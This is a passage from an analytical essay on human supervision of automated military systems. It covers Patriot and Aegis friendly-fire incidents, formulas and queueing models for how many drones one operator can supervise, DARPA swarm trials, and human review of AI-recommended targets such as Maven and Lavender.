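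The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that, if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. Both figures could be right if they are measured from different starting points. A crew could question a label and perhaps call another unit in a minute, but could do little more than glance at the label in ten seconds.

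Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile might have killed the crew. The American investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The rules therefore allowed a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft whose IFF was broken.

It is unclear how much the computer did by itself. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. The British account, in which the crew launched the missile, is consistent with that. If so, the human in the loop did not help, because the operator approved the computer's mistake.

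### The F/A-18

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before a battery fired. Hawley's account of what followed shows how their precaution failed:

1. Batteries left their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that they could not fire.
2. On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.
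3. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He wanted to prepare for an engagement, not start one.
4. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The director either did not know this or forgot it.
5. The computer already had a target, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
6. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the place where the missile should have been. It found an F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

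Under the standby practice, a person approved a firing by making a launcher ready, instead of vetoing one. But the director used "ready" in its ordinary sense, and he had no separate command for preparing a launcher without firing it.

In the official account, by contrast, the launch was deliberate and the main error was misidentification. Newdick (2026), in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, summarises US Central Command's finding that two batteries each mistook the jet itself for a missile. Their matching reports made the operators and the command centre more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain how.

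Hawley's version accounts for more of the detail, and his team read the inquiry documents. The two versions may overlap, since a director who believed the missile was real would have had less reason to be careful about the order. The matching reports were weaker evidence than they seemed. If two batteries each have a one-in-ten chance of a false report and their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in a hundred, but if the same interference or software flaw misleads both, that chance may be close to one in ten.

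An Army board concluded that the director had enough information to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crew had acted as the Army trained them to. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask first, so this largely removed Patriot from the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. If Iraq had fired another, a rule meant to protect friendly aircraft might have kept a crew from intercepting it in time.

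### Why Hawley thought it would happen

The US batteries had 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18%. With so few engagements, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 52%, assuming each one carried the same risk.

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot wrongly engaged about one in 20,000. Because real enemy missiles are so rare, a system can leave more than 99.99% of friendly flights alone and still be wrong in nearly one shot out of five. Crews who watched it handle friendly traffic correctly day after day had no way to learn how often its instructions to fire were wrong.

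In 2004, Hawley, an Army psychologist, led an assessment of the shootdowns. He traces the trouble to what he calls undisciplined automation, in which designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators without checking whether people could do it. Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers looked for technical fixes, but the crews' training and procedures did not account for these errors, and nobody tested the assumption that operators would catch them.

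Training made the crews less likely to catch the system's errors. Crews practised fixed drills, and units judged them on how well they performed the routine. The Army often put inexperienced people in key positions, and its air-defence culture taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Hawley argues that by 2003 the operators were at the end of a chain of decisions other people had made years earlier.

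He had reason to favour this explanation because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But other investigators reached similar conclusions. The British inquiry also criticised the way crews were trained to trust the system, and the Army's own board said that crews with so little training should not operate such a lethal weapon.

The Defense Science Board gave more weight to equipment. It found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems shared much less information than people assumed. It also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board judged the defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success and did not propose abandoning automation. It recommended fixing IFF, setting up safe corridors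 for returning aircraft, giving operators more control, and training crews in confusing situations without warning them in advance.

### What the Army changed

The clearest improvement was a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). It does what commanders had wanted from the standby practice, but lets a crew ready its launchers without also giving permission to fire.

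The Army also tried a larger command post for each battalion, modelled on a warship's combat information centre, because two people in a van could no longer manage the job. Instructors added situations like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews how to question the computer's labels.

In 2006 the Army tested the new command post with upgraded software. Hawley's team found that the crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. Fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still frequent in the test.

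His team then worked with the air-defence school on a different kind of training, in which expert instructors took crews repeatedly through difficult cases. A trial with an operational unit went well, and units could buy the training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. It also kept moving people to new jobs before they became proficient, although reaching even a basic professional standard takes several years. After a later test, the Pentagon's testing director reported that Patriot required more expertise than Army training provided.

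### How the Navy uses Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system can also identify and engage targets automatically, but Kahn and colleagues describe the Navy as favouring human judgement. Several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Army guidance from 2002, by contrast, made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The comparison suggests that much of the difference in supervision comes from the organisation using the weapon.

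The Navy's approach has its own weaknesses. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that IFF might be faulty and told them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not answer. If time was short, they had to assume it was an enemy, as the Patriot crew concluded about the Tornado.

In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Its Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported a military aircraft descending. Trusting the system more would have saved the airliner, even though less trust in Patriot might have saved the Tornado in 2003. Crews who are told to be more sceptical therefore also need to know when the system tends to be wrong.

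A more recent case shows that people can over-rely on a system even when they make the decision to fire. In December 2024, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two American F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed the other. Both crews survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF and its data link with other units had been failing for some time, but the sailors on duty did not know IFF was down. They had just taken over from another shift, according to The Washington Times (2025).

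According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the sailors mistakenly believed that both systems were working, so they treated the absence of a friendly signal as evidence of an enemy. The strike group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, even though someone had called over the radio to stop shooting. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, so its crew also had little practice working with the aircraft they were protecting.

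The two naval cases show that keeping people in charge of the decision does not prevent mistakes when they misread the display or do not know that part of it has failed. This evidence does not show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer, because the two services face different threats and there are no comparable figures for how often each system engages a target or how often a crew prevents a mistake.

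### Was the job impossible, badly designed or badly taught?

Hawley has become more pessimistic. In 2007 he recommended better controls and more expert crews. Ten years later he wrote that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and that he was no longer sure what adequate training would be. He describes a "dangerous middle ground" in which machines still need people to step in but people are bad at it. If he is right, the Army should limit what Patriot may do automatically instead of relying on operators to catch its errors.

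The shootdowns don't prove that the job was impossible. If the British figure of a minute is right, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had time to question the computer's label, and with better communications links they would have had more information to check it against. The F/A-18 case, as Hawley tells it, looks more like a design failure. A separate consent control would have prevented the accidental launch whoever was on duty, although a director who believed the missile was real might have consented anyway.

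That possibility is the best argument for blaming training, since only a crew that knew about false tracks would have had a reason to hesitate. But even an operator who knows the system perfectly may stop paying attention when nothing happens for hours.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Crews with standard or expert training would use either the old controls or redesigned ones, and all of them would see the same mix of real missiles and false tracks. In the table, a crew fails if it fires on too many false tracks or lets too many real missiles through.

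| Explanation | Standard training, old controls | Standard training, new controls | Expert training, old controls | Expert training, new controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible job | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Bad design | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Bad training | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Bad design and bad training | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The 2003 war roughly corresponds to the first column of results and the 2006 test to the second. Crews failed in both, which is evidence against blaming design alone, unless the new design was also poor. The Army has not published comparable results for the other two columns, so it isn't yet clear whether the job is impossible or crews were badly trained for it.

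If expert crews in the experiment rejected 80% of false tracks and ordinary crews 50%, about 40 false tracks per group would usually be enough to reveal the difference, provided the tracks were spread over many crews. Running the experiment once with ten seconds to decide and once with a minute would also show how much the disputed Tornado figure matters.

Reproducing the boredom would be hard. A crew that knows a test has begun is already alert, so the false tracks would have to appear without warning during long, ordinary shifts. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real luggage. A Patriot unit could do this only on a simulator or with launchers that could not fire, and crews would have to be unable to distinguish either setup from live duty.

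## How many systems one person can supervise

An operator with a working link and enough time to judge one machine may still not have time to judge a second. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can control at once to an acceptable standard. Published figures range from one drone to more than a hundred robots, mostly because the operators studied were doing very different jobs.

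### The fan-out formula

The usual estimate needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can run alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person must attend to it to bring its performance back up. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, take the formula from earlier work on ground robots:

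*FO* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

Suppose a scout drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of its operator's attention. While it flies, the operator can attend to six other drones for 20 seconds each, so one person can supervise seven drones.

Supervising seven drones leaves the operator no spare time. Each drone goes through a 140-second cycle, and the seven together need 140 seconds of attention per cycle, so the operator can never stop to answer the radio or look at the wider situation. This also works only if each drone needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one.

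Interaction time includes picking out the machine that needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. The recall step may take longer than designers expect. An operator who turns from a drone following a convoy to one that has lost its position has to rebuild a mental picture of the second drone's surroundings, much as drivers in the takeover experiments had to rebuild their picture of the traffic around them.

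Neglect time depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. If the scout drone flies into a jammed valley and needs help every 20 seconds, its operator's fan-out falls from seven to two. A manufacturer who quotes a single number for a drone is therefore assuming a particular mission, usually without saying which one.

### Adding the time machines spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that help arrives as soon as a machine needs it. Mitchell and colleagues drop that assumption and distinguish three causes of waiting. A machine waits while the operator works out what to do about it. It may also wait in a queue while the operator helps another machine, or wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Their version of the formula is

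*FO* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT* − Σ*WTI*) + 1

where *WT* is the total waiting time and Σ*WTI* is the part of it that falls within interactions. The formula subtracts that part because *IT* already contains it. What remains in the denominator is interaction time plus the time spent in the queue and the time spent unnoticed. The table applies this to the scout drone, with invented waiting times for each interaction.

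| Time in the queue | Time unnoticed | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 s | 7 |
| 10 s | 0 s | 5 |
| 10 s | 10 s | 4 |
| 10 s | 30 s | 3 |
| 10 s | 90 s | 2 |

The lower figures show the fleet size at which, on average, one drone at any moment is either getting help or waiting for it. They do not show how much work the operator can do, because a waiting drone takes up none of the operator's time. A commander might accept three stranded drones at a time in order to run a larger fleet of cheap scouts, but might not accept even one if the drones were armed.

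The formula is also partly circular, because it uses waiting time to calculate how many machines one operator can supervise, but waiting time depends on that number. Modeling the queue can solve this problem.

### How waits grow in a queue

In the simplest model, requests for help arrive at random and the operator deals with them one at a time, in order. The tasks average 20 seconds, but many are shorter and a few are much longer. If ρ is the operator's utilisation, the share of their time that tasks take up, the average wait before the operator starts on a request is

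20 × ρ/(1 − ρ) seconds

| Utilisation | Average wait | Requests still waiting after 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 s | 18% |
| 50% | 20 s | 34% |
| 70% | 47 s | 56% |
| 90% | 180 s | 83% |

Waits grow steeply as an operator gets busier because less time is left to clear a backlog. At 90% utilisation, the operator has six spare minutes an hour, so one burst of requests can delay all the requests after it.

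The last column uses the 15 seconds that a Patriot crew has for its veto. An operator at 70% utilisation would still be busy with something else when more than half of those windows closed. Even an operator who started at once would need 20 seconds on average to finish. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research that operators should spend no more than 70% of their time on interactions. That may be a sensible limit on the workload people can sustain, but it doesn't ensure a quick response.

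If every task took exactly 20 seconds, the average wait would halve, to 23 seconds at 70% utilisation and 90 seconds at 90%. Handling urgent requests first would shorten their wait, provided the software could identify them. That may be difficult when, as in the Tornado's case, the urgent question is whether the computer's own label is right.

The model also assumes an endless supply of requests, but a drone that is already waiting doesn't send another, so waits in a small fleet are shorter than the model predicts. If the scout drones' neglect and interaction times vary at random around the same averages, an operator with seven drones is busy 81% of the time, a request waits 32 seconds on average, and about two drones are waiting or getting help at any moment. With four drones, the operator is busy 53% of the time, the average wait is 11 seconds, and the average number of drones waiting or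 getting help is below one. By the standard in Mitchell and colleagues' formula, one person can therefore handle at most four of these drones, even if that person notices every request at once.

Real requests often arrive together, because one jammer or one storm can affect the whole fleet. If all seven drones lose navigation at the same moment, the last one waits two minutes for the operator. A smaller fleet shortens the queue, but an operator with very little to do is more likely to stop paying attention.

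### Four drones, 12 people

Mitchell and colleagues tested their ideas in a simulated mission against enemy air defences. Twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four highly autonomous drones that had 19 targets to destroy in 30 minutes. The drones flew themselves along planned routes, but the operators had to get each one to its targets on time, steer it out of danger and respond to new orders. Each person did one session with seven unexpected changes to the plan and another with 13.

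Each person used one of four versions of the software:

- The manual version listed targets and arrival times in a table, and the operator armed and fired every weapon.
- The timeline version showed the same information as coloured bars, one row per drone.
- The advice version also highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead and suggested which attacks to postpone.
- The veto version armed and fired the weapons itself, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to object.

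In the session with seven changes, performance did not differ significantly between the versions. In the busier session, people with the veto version scored best and people with the advice version scored worst. The advice had encouraged them to perfect the whole schedule instead of dealing with the next few minutes. They kept asking headquarters to postpone attacks and meanwhile neglected other drones. The simulator approved about 12% of requests made a minute ahead and 86% of those made 15 minutes ahead. The participants knew that earlier requests were more likely to be approved, but not how much more likely.

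Once in the quieter sessions and seven times in the busier ones, operators let a drone destroy a target that headquarters had taken off the list. The report's summary links these errors to the veto version, although the manual version did badly too. With three people per version, eight errors are too few to show which software was safer. They are better evidence that a faster pace leads to wrong attacks, since the number rose from one to seven with the same people and software.

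Operators' failure to notice that drones needed help accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones, while the queue accounted for only 5% and 11%. A queue model that assumes operators notice every problem immediately therefore leaves out most of the delay that these operators caused. Faster decision aids would not remove this delay, because an operator can't decide faster about a problem they haven't seen.

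Teams whose drones spent more time unnoticed scored much lower. Part of that relationship is built into the measurements, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting time. But the result fits the researchers' conclusion that the need to keep track of events limits how many vehicles one person can supervise, however good the software is.

### Why the published numbers differ

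Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared studies of how many systems one person can supervise. They divide the control of a drone into three layers: keeping it stable in flight, navigating, and managing the mission, which includes its cameras and weapons. The inner layers, stability and navigation, come first because a drone has to stay in the air to carry out its mission. An operator who has to fly by hand has little attention left for anything else, so one person can handle more drones as software takes over the inner layers.

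| Machines | What was left to the operator | Number per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance drones | Navigation and cameras, with some automated help | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Managing the mission and changing the plan | About 5 |
| Munitions that search an area | Setting goals for the group | Up to 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Redirecting missiles in flight | Up to 12 |

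These figures vary in quality. The estimate of two reconnaissance drones depends on reliable automation. The figure of eight search munitions assumes that the munitions could find targets and choose which munition should attack without human help, which no munition in service could do at the time. The figure of 12 comes from an experiment with Navy personnel, but a cruise missile in flight requires few kinds of decision. The researchers doubted that the studies were meaningfully comparable, because the studies differed in their levels of automation and definitions of control.

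A US defence review, *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, found a similar pattern. One operator could control up to 16 craft when only choosing destinations, seven for moderately complex tasks, and four for complex work with craft of different types. The review found no evidence that anyone could keep a complete mental picture of more than about 16 objects, so a person directing a hundred would have to work without one.

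Designers disagree about whether operators of several drones should approve actions or veto them. In a 2002 experiment by Heath Ruff and colleagues, operators supervising up to four drones performed better and had better awareness when they approved actions than when they could veto them. In a later experiment, the two methods worked about equally well, because people with a veto usually carried out the computer's suggestion themselves before the countdown ended. Shortening the countdown raised workload and lowered performance. But Mitchell and colleagues' veto version scored best when the pace was high.

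These results may be compatible. Requiring approval makes an operator look at every action, which helps when there are few, but each extra drone adds more approvals to the queue. Operators can respond by approving without looking. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment with four, six and eight combat drones in which people came to accept proposals automatically because they were usually correct, and the drones attacked more things that were not targets. The designers settled on a limit of four drones.

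Parasuraman (2009) found that people supervising several uncrewed vehicles detected more changes, and had a lower workload, when automation took over part of the job. The benefit was larger when the automation started only after a person's detection rate had fallen below a set level. This suggests that a fixed ratio of drones to operators is a poor design, and that a system could shift work to software or a colleague when the operator starts missing things. The system would first have to measure what the operator is missing, which is easy in a laboratory where researchers control the changes and much harder in combat.

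### The trials with more than 100 robots

The best evidence for much larger numbers comes from OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that developed swarms of up to 250 small drones and ground robots for use in towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 at a mock town at Fort Campbell, and concluded that one person can supervise 100 robots of different types.

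Two people took turns as swarm commander, in shifts of 1 to 3.5 hours. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used it for several hours a week. The commander sat in a building out of sight of the swarm and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The researchers collected workload data in 12 shifts. Rain forced four of these into a hotel conference room, where all the robots were simulated. On most of the main outdoor days, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real robots and at least 30 simulated ones.

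The commander started mission plans that the team had written beforehand, one stage at a time, or added tactics from a menu, such as surveying a building or returning to base. Software then chose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route, so the commander didn't steer them. In one shift, the commander launched the opening plan within seconds, and the plan's eight tactics sent out dozens of vehicles. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024), Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

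An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, using heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload, which occurred in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or 3.1%. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) However, the paper's abstract says the commander's workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently".

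Both statements are accurate. The overloads totaled about half an hour in 17 hours of data, but they came in short bursts across eight of the 12 shifts.

The average also understates overload during the busiest periods. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible. In those 35 minutes, 16.2% of the estimates showed overload. The score peaked while the commander was checking which robots were still stuck near the launch area and whether returning robots had finished their tasks or been knocked out. The longest overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. It came after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was working out how many robots were still active and which needed new batteries. In both cases, the commander had switched from directing the group to checking individual robots.

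The workload scores could be too low or too high. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. This could hide overload in a job that consists largely of looking. Stress seems to have raised the scores by making the commander's heart beat faster. The commanders mostly rated their own workload lower than the algorithm did.

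A more basic limitation is that the study measured how hard the commanders worked, not how many mistakes they caught. The trials didn't include a robot with a wrong instruction to test whether the commander would notice. Identification was also easy, because the robots read printed codes that marked hostile fighters, civilians and bombs, and looked up what each code meant. The trials therefore show that a trained person can direct a swarm through a mission, but not that the same person could tell whether a particular robot was about to attack a civilian.

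Counting only "one person" also leaves out the team members who placed the robots, watched for accidents, swapped batteries and walked among the grounded drones to put them back into play. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the human work into five roles, including a commander who made the plan, a separate operator who controlled the swarm directly, and an engineer who looked after the swarm's health. An army planning for one commander per hundred robots would need these other people too.

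The swarm also depended on its radio network, and a commander who controls a hundred robots through one network can lose control of all of them at once. On 17 November, network faults delayed the mission by about an hour and a half, and each network restart required restarting every robot.

### Noticing one drone among many

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested part of what OFFSET left out. Volunteers recruited online watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map in a flock. Each drone was red, blue, green or yellow. Two to four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. At the end, the viewer had to report its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7.

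The researchers studied how people respond when the size of a swarm changes. In the first study, 16 people watched clips of flocks of 4 to 20 drones. From one clip to the next, the flock grew by two drones, shrank by two or stayed the same size. These small changes had little effect on accuracy. However, people tended to report an equal or higher workload after the flock shrank than when it had been that size all along, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over. After the flock grew, they reported an equal or lower workload.

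In the second study, 18 people saw flocks of 8 to 24 drones whose size changed by up to 16. People identified the missing drone less accurately after the flock grew by eight than when it had already been that size, and more accurately after it shrank by eight. The carry-over in workload disappeared, perhaps because a large change made people start afresh.

For a military operator, the main risk would come at a handover. Someone watching 12 drones who suddenly receives eight more from a colleague may be worse at spotting a loss than someone who has had all 20 from the start. Adding the drones a few at a time might help, although the experiment tested only a few seconds of watching after each change.

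The task was much simpler than supervision. The viewers had no other work and no training beyond a short tutorial, and someone who saw nothing could still guess the colour correctly about a quarter of the time. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often report a vanished drone. That would leave people with the faults that software can't recognise, such as a drone flying perfectly towards the wrong building. These faults are probably harder to notice than a disappearance, because nothing on the screen looks out of place.

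The kind of vehicle matters as well as the number. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, 18 students and researchers at Cranfield University monitored one simulated vehicle at a time, either a car or a drone. Up to three other vehicles closed in on it, and the participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. With camera views alone, they rated their situational awareness at 21.3 on average for the car and 16.0 for the drone. They also rated the drone as more work.

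A vest that signalled each danger's direction and height by where it vibrated raised people's average rating of their own awareness in the drone scenario to 21.5, without a significant change in workload. Wearers first had to learn which spot on the vest stood for which direction. The result is encouraging, but how aware people felt may differ from how much they noticed. There were also more possible sources of danger in the drone scenario (14) than in the car scenario (eight), so the experiment can't separate the effect of flying from the effect of having more to watch. A vest that signals danger around one drone might be confusing if it had to cover ten.

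The study still gives a reason not to apply results from ground robots to aircraft. If one drone takes more attention than one car, a person who can supervise six robots on a road may manage fewer in the air.

### One operator for many drones in practice

For at least two decades, armed forces have wanted one person to supervise several drones, instead of needing several people for each drone. Mitchell and colleagues noted in 2005 that a Predator, a large American armed drone, needed a crew of three and a much larger support staff. *GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising complex automated systems, cites a 2019 DARPA description in which each aircraft still normally needed at least one operator. It contrasts this with CODE, a DARPA programme in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation.

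The trials without communications are impressive tests of the aircraft, but they provide little evidence about supervision. The commander set the mission beforehand and wasn't supervising the aircraft while out of contact with it.

The war in Ukraine shows a similar difference. In accounts from 2026, each pilot still usually flies one short-range attack drone by hand until the last stretch. Automation has made the end of the attack easier, but the pilot is still occupied until then. The interceptor drones whose operators choose a target with one click come closer to letting one person use several at once, because each takes much less work.

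Larger groups of drones have operated with less human supervision. Nobody judged the individual targets of the ten quadcopters in the Bakhmut test. If Ukraine launches Hornets by the hundred, as Nick Brown described, one decision to launch covers many drones, but nobody has to watch them all afterwards. Neither case is evidence that one person can supervise many armed drones.

Better automation could let each pilot supervise more drones. Suppose an attack drone takes six minutes to reach its target area. If software flies the first five and a half minutes and the pilot spends the last 30 seconds finding and marking a target, the neglect time is 330 seconds and the interaction time is 30. The formula gives a fan-out of 12.

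However, the pilot could handle 12 drones only if they arrived one at a time, 30 seconds apart. Attackers often want drones to arrive together, because that makes them harder to shoot down. If all 12 reached the target area at once, the pilot could judge one, and the others would have to circle under fire, attack without a judgement or turn back.

### Directing a group, noticing faults and judging force

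The number of machines one person can supervise depends on what the person has to do. The OFFSET commanders could direct more than a hundred because they gave orders to groups, and directing a large group takes hardly more effort than directing a small one. A commander who starts a survey of eight buildings makes the same decision whether software sends 20 drones or 40. The limit for this kind of work depends on how often the plan has to change.

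Faults get harder to notice with each machine a person supervises. Software can raise the number one person can handle by reporting low batteries, lost links and blocked routes. The evidence suggests that one person can supervise far fewer machines when the faults are ones only a person would recognise. Even in the four-drone experiment, operators failed to notice problems for most of the time those problems waited for attention, and the OFFSET commanders' workload rose when they had to check on individual robots.

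When a person has to judge each use of force, the number of machines they can supervise depends on how many judgements the machines require and when. Suppose each judgement takes 20 seconds. A hundred drones that each need one judgement an hour would take up 56% of an operator's time, and the average wait in the simple queue would be 25 seconds. If each drone needed a judgement every ten minutes, the same fleet would require five operators to keep utilisation below 70%. The ratio of drones to operators is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone will have time to look at a target.

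Those averages also apply only if the drones can wait. If two of them find targets at the same moment and each has a 30-second window, an operator who needs 20 seconds per judgement will finish the first in time and the second ten seconds too late. A force that wants a person to judge every attack must then provide a second operator, stagger the attacks or make the drones hold fire until someone is free.

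## Approving AI-recommended targets in large numbers

Software that recommends targets can overload the people who approve them even when the targets are stationary and every communications link works. A barracks or a radar station stays in the same place for years, so a reviewer could spend an hour on it. But if the software recommends hundreds of such targets and commanders want to strike them all within a day, reviewers may not have an hour for each one.

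### From sensor data to approval

The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes for the US military, grew out of the Maven image-recognition project. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how it works:

1. Maven gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.
2. It lists possible targets by type, such as missile batteries or radar stations, and ranks them by strategic importance.
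3. For each target, it suggests a unit to carry out the strike, a weapon and a direction of attack.
4. People review the target, and a commander decides whether to strike.
5. After the strike, Maven reviews the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

This arrangement keeps a human in the loop. Traditionally, the commander approved a target after intelligence analysts, imagery specialists and lawyers had worked on it. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that Maven now comes between the original intelligence and the later reviews. The reviewers therefore start with what Maven shows them.

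A real check has at least four parts. The reviewer opens the images or reports behind the recommendation and checks whether reports that agree come from the same original source. They confirm the target's identity, since a militant may have given his phone to his brother. They find out who lives or works nearby and at what hours people are there. They check how old the information is, because the building's use may have changed or the person may have left.

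If these four parts take ten minutes in total, a reviewer can review six targets an hour, compared with 180 at 20 seconds each. The last two columns of the table use the number of targets US forces struck on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran and the number of people an Israeli system reportedly marked in Gaza.

| Time per target | Targets per reviewer per hour | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewer-hours for 37,000 targets |
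|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 6 | 206 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 33 | 1,233 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 167 | 6,167 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 1,000 | 37,000 |

Checking 1,000 targets in one day, at ten minutes each, would take about 30 people split across three shifts, if each person spent 70% of the shift on reviews. The US armed forces could provide that many people, so proper review at that scale is possible. An army that doesn't do it has chosen not to provide the staff or the time.

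When software recommends targets faster than reviewers can check them, the backlog keeps growing. If it sends 20 targets an hour to a reviewer who can check six, 112 are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift. The reviewer can keep up only by cutting each check from ten minutes to three.

### Lavender

The best-known account of very short checks is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI targeting in the Gaza war. They described software called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the traits of known militants from surveillance data and looked for them in other people. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as possible targets.

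According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people selected by Lavender by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the intelligence behind it.

The figure of 20 seconds comes from a senior officer, whom the magazine calls B, who said he spent about that long on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks, and he could tell from a recording of the target's voice. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A strike still required an estimate of civilian casualties, but two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Sources said it did so without weighing each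 case.

B.'s check that a target was male could catch few of the mistakes he described. He said most arose when a militant gave his phone to his son, an older brother or another man, all of whom would pass the check.

His account also suggests that lack of time was not the only problem. Reviewing 60 targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. If he had done nothing else in an eight-hour shift, he could have spent eight minutes on each. He may have had other duties, but he said that officers stopped making closer checks once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would not have lengthened these 20-second checks.

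If 10% of 37,000 people were marked wrongly, that is 3,700. With 400 people in the sample, the true error rate would probably lie between 7% and 13%. However, B. said the army lowered the score needed for an attack on days when it ran short of targets. Lavender then marked more police officers and civil defence workers, so the error rate was probably higher on those days than in the sample. Affiliation with Hamas is also a looser standard than membership of its armed wing.

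The Israeli military rejects this account. In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It also says that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm.

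This disagreement may partly be between rules and practice, since the statement describes what the directives require and the officers describe what they did. But the two sides also contradict each other directly about the software. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. His description of the system is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it uses AI to identify militants. In November 2023, the military had also acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

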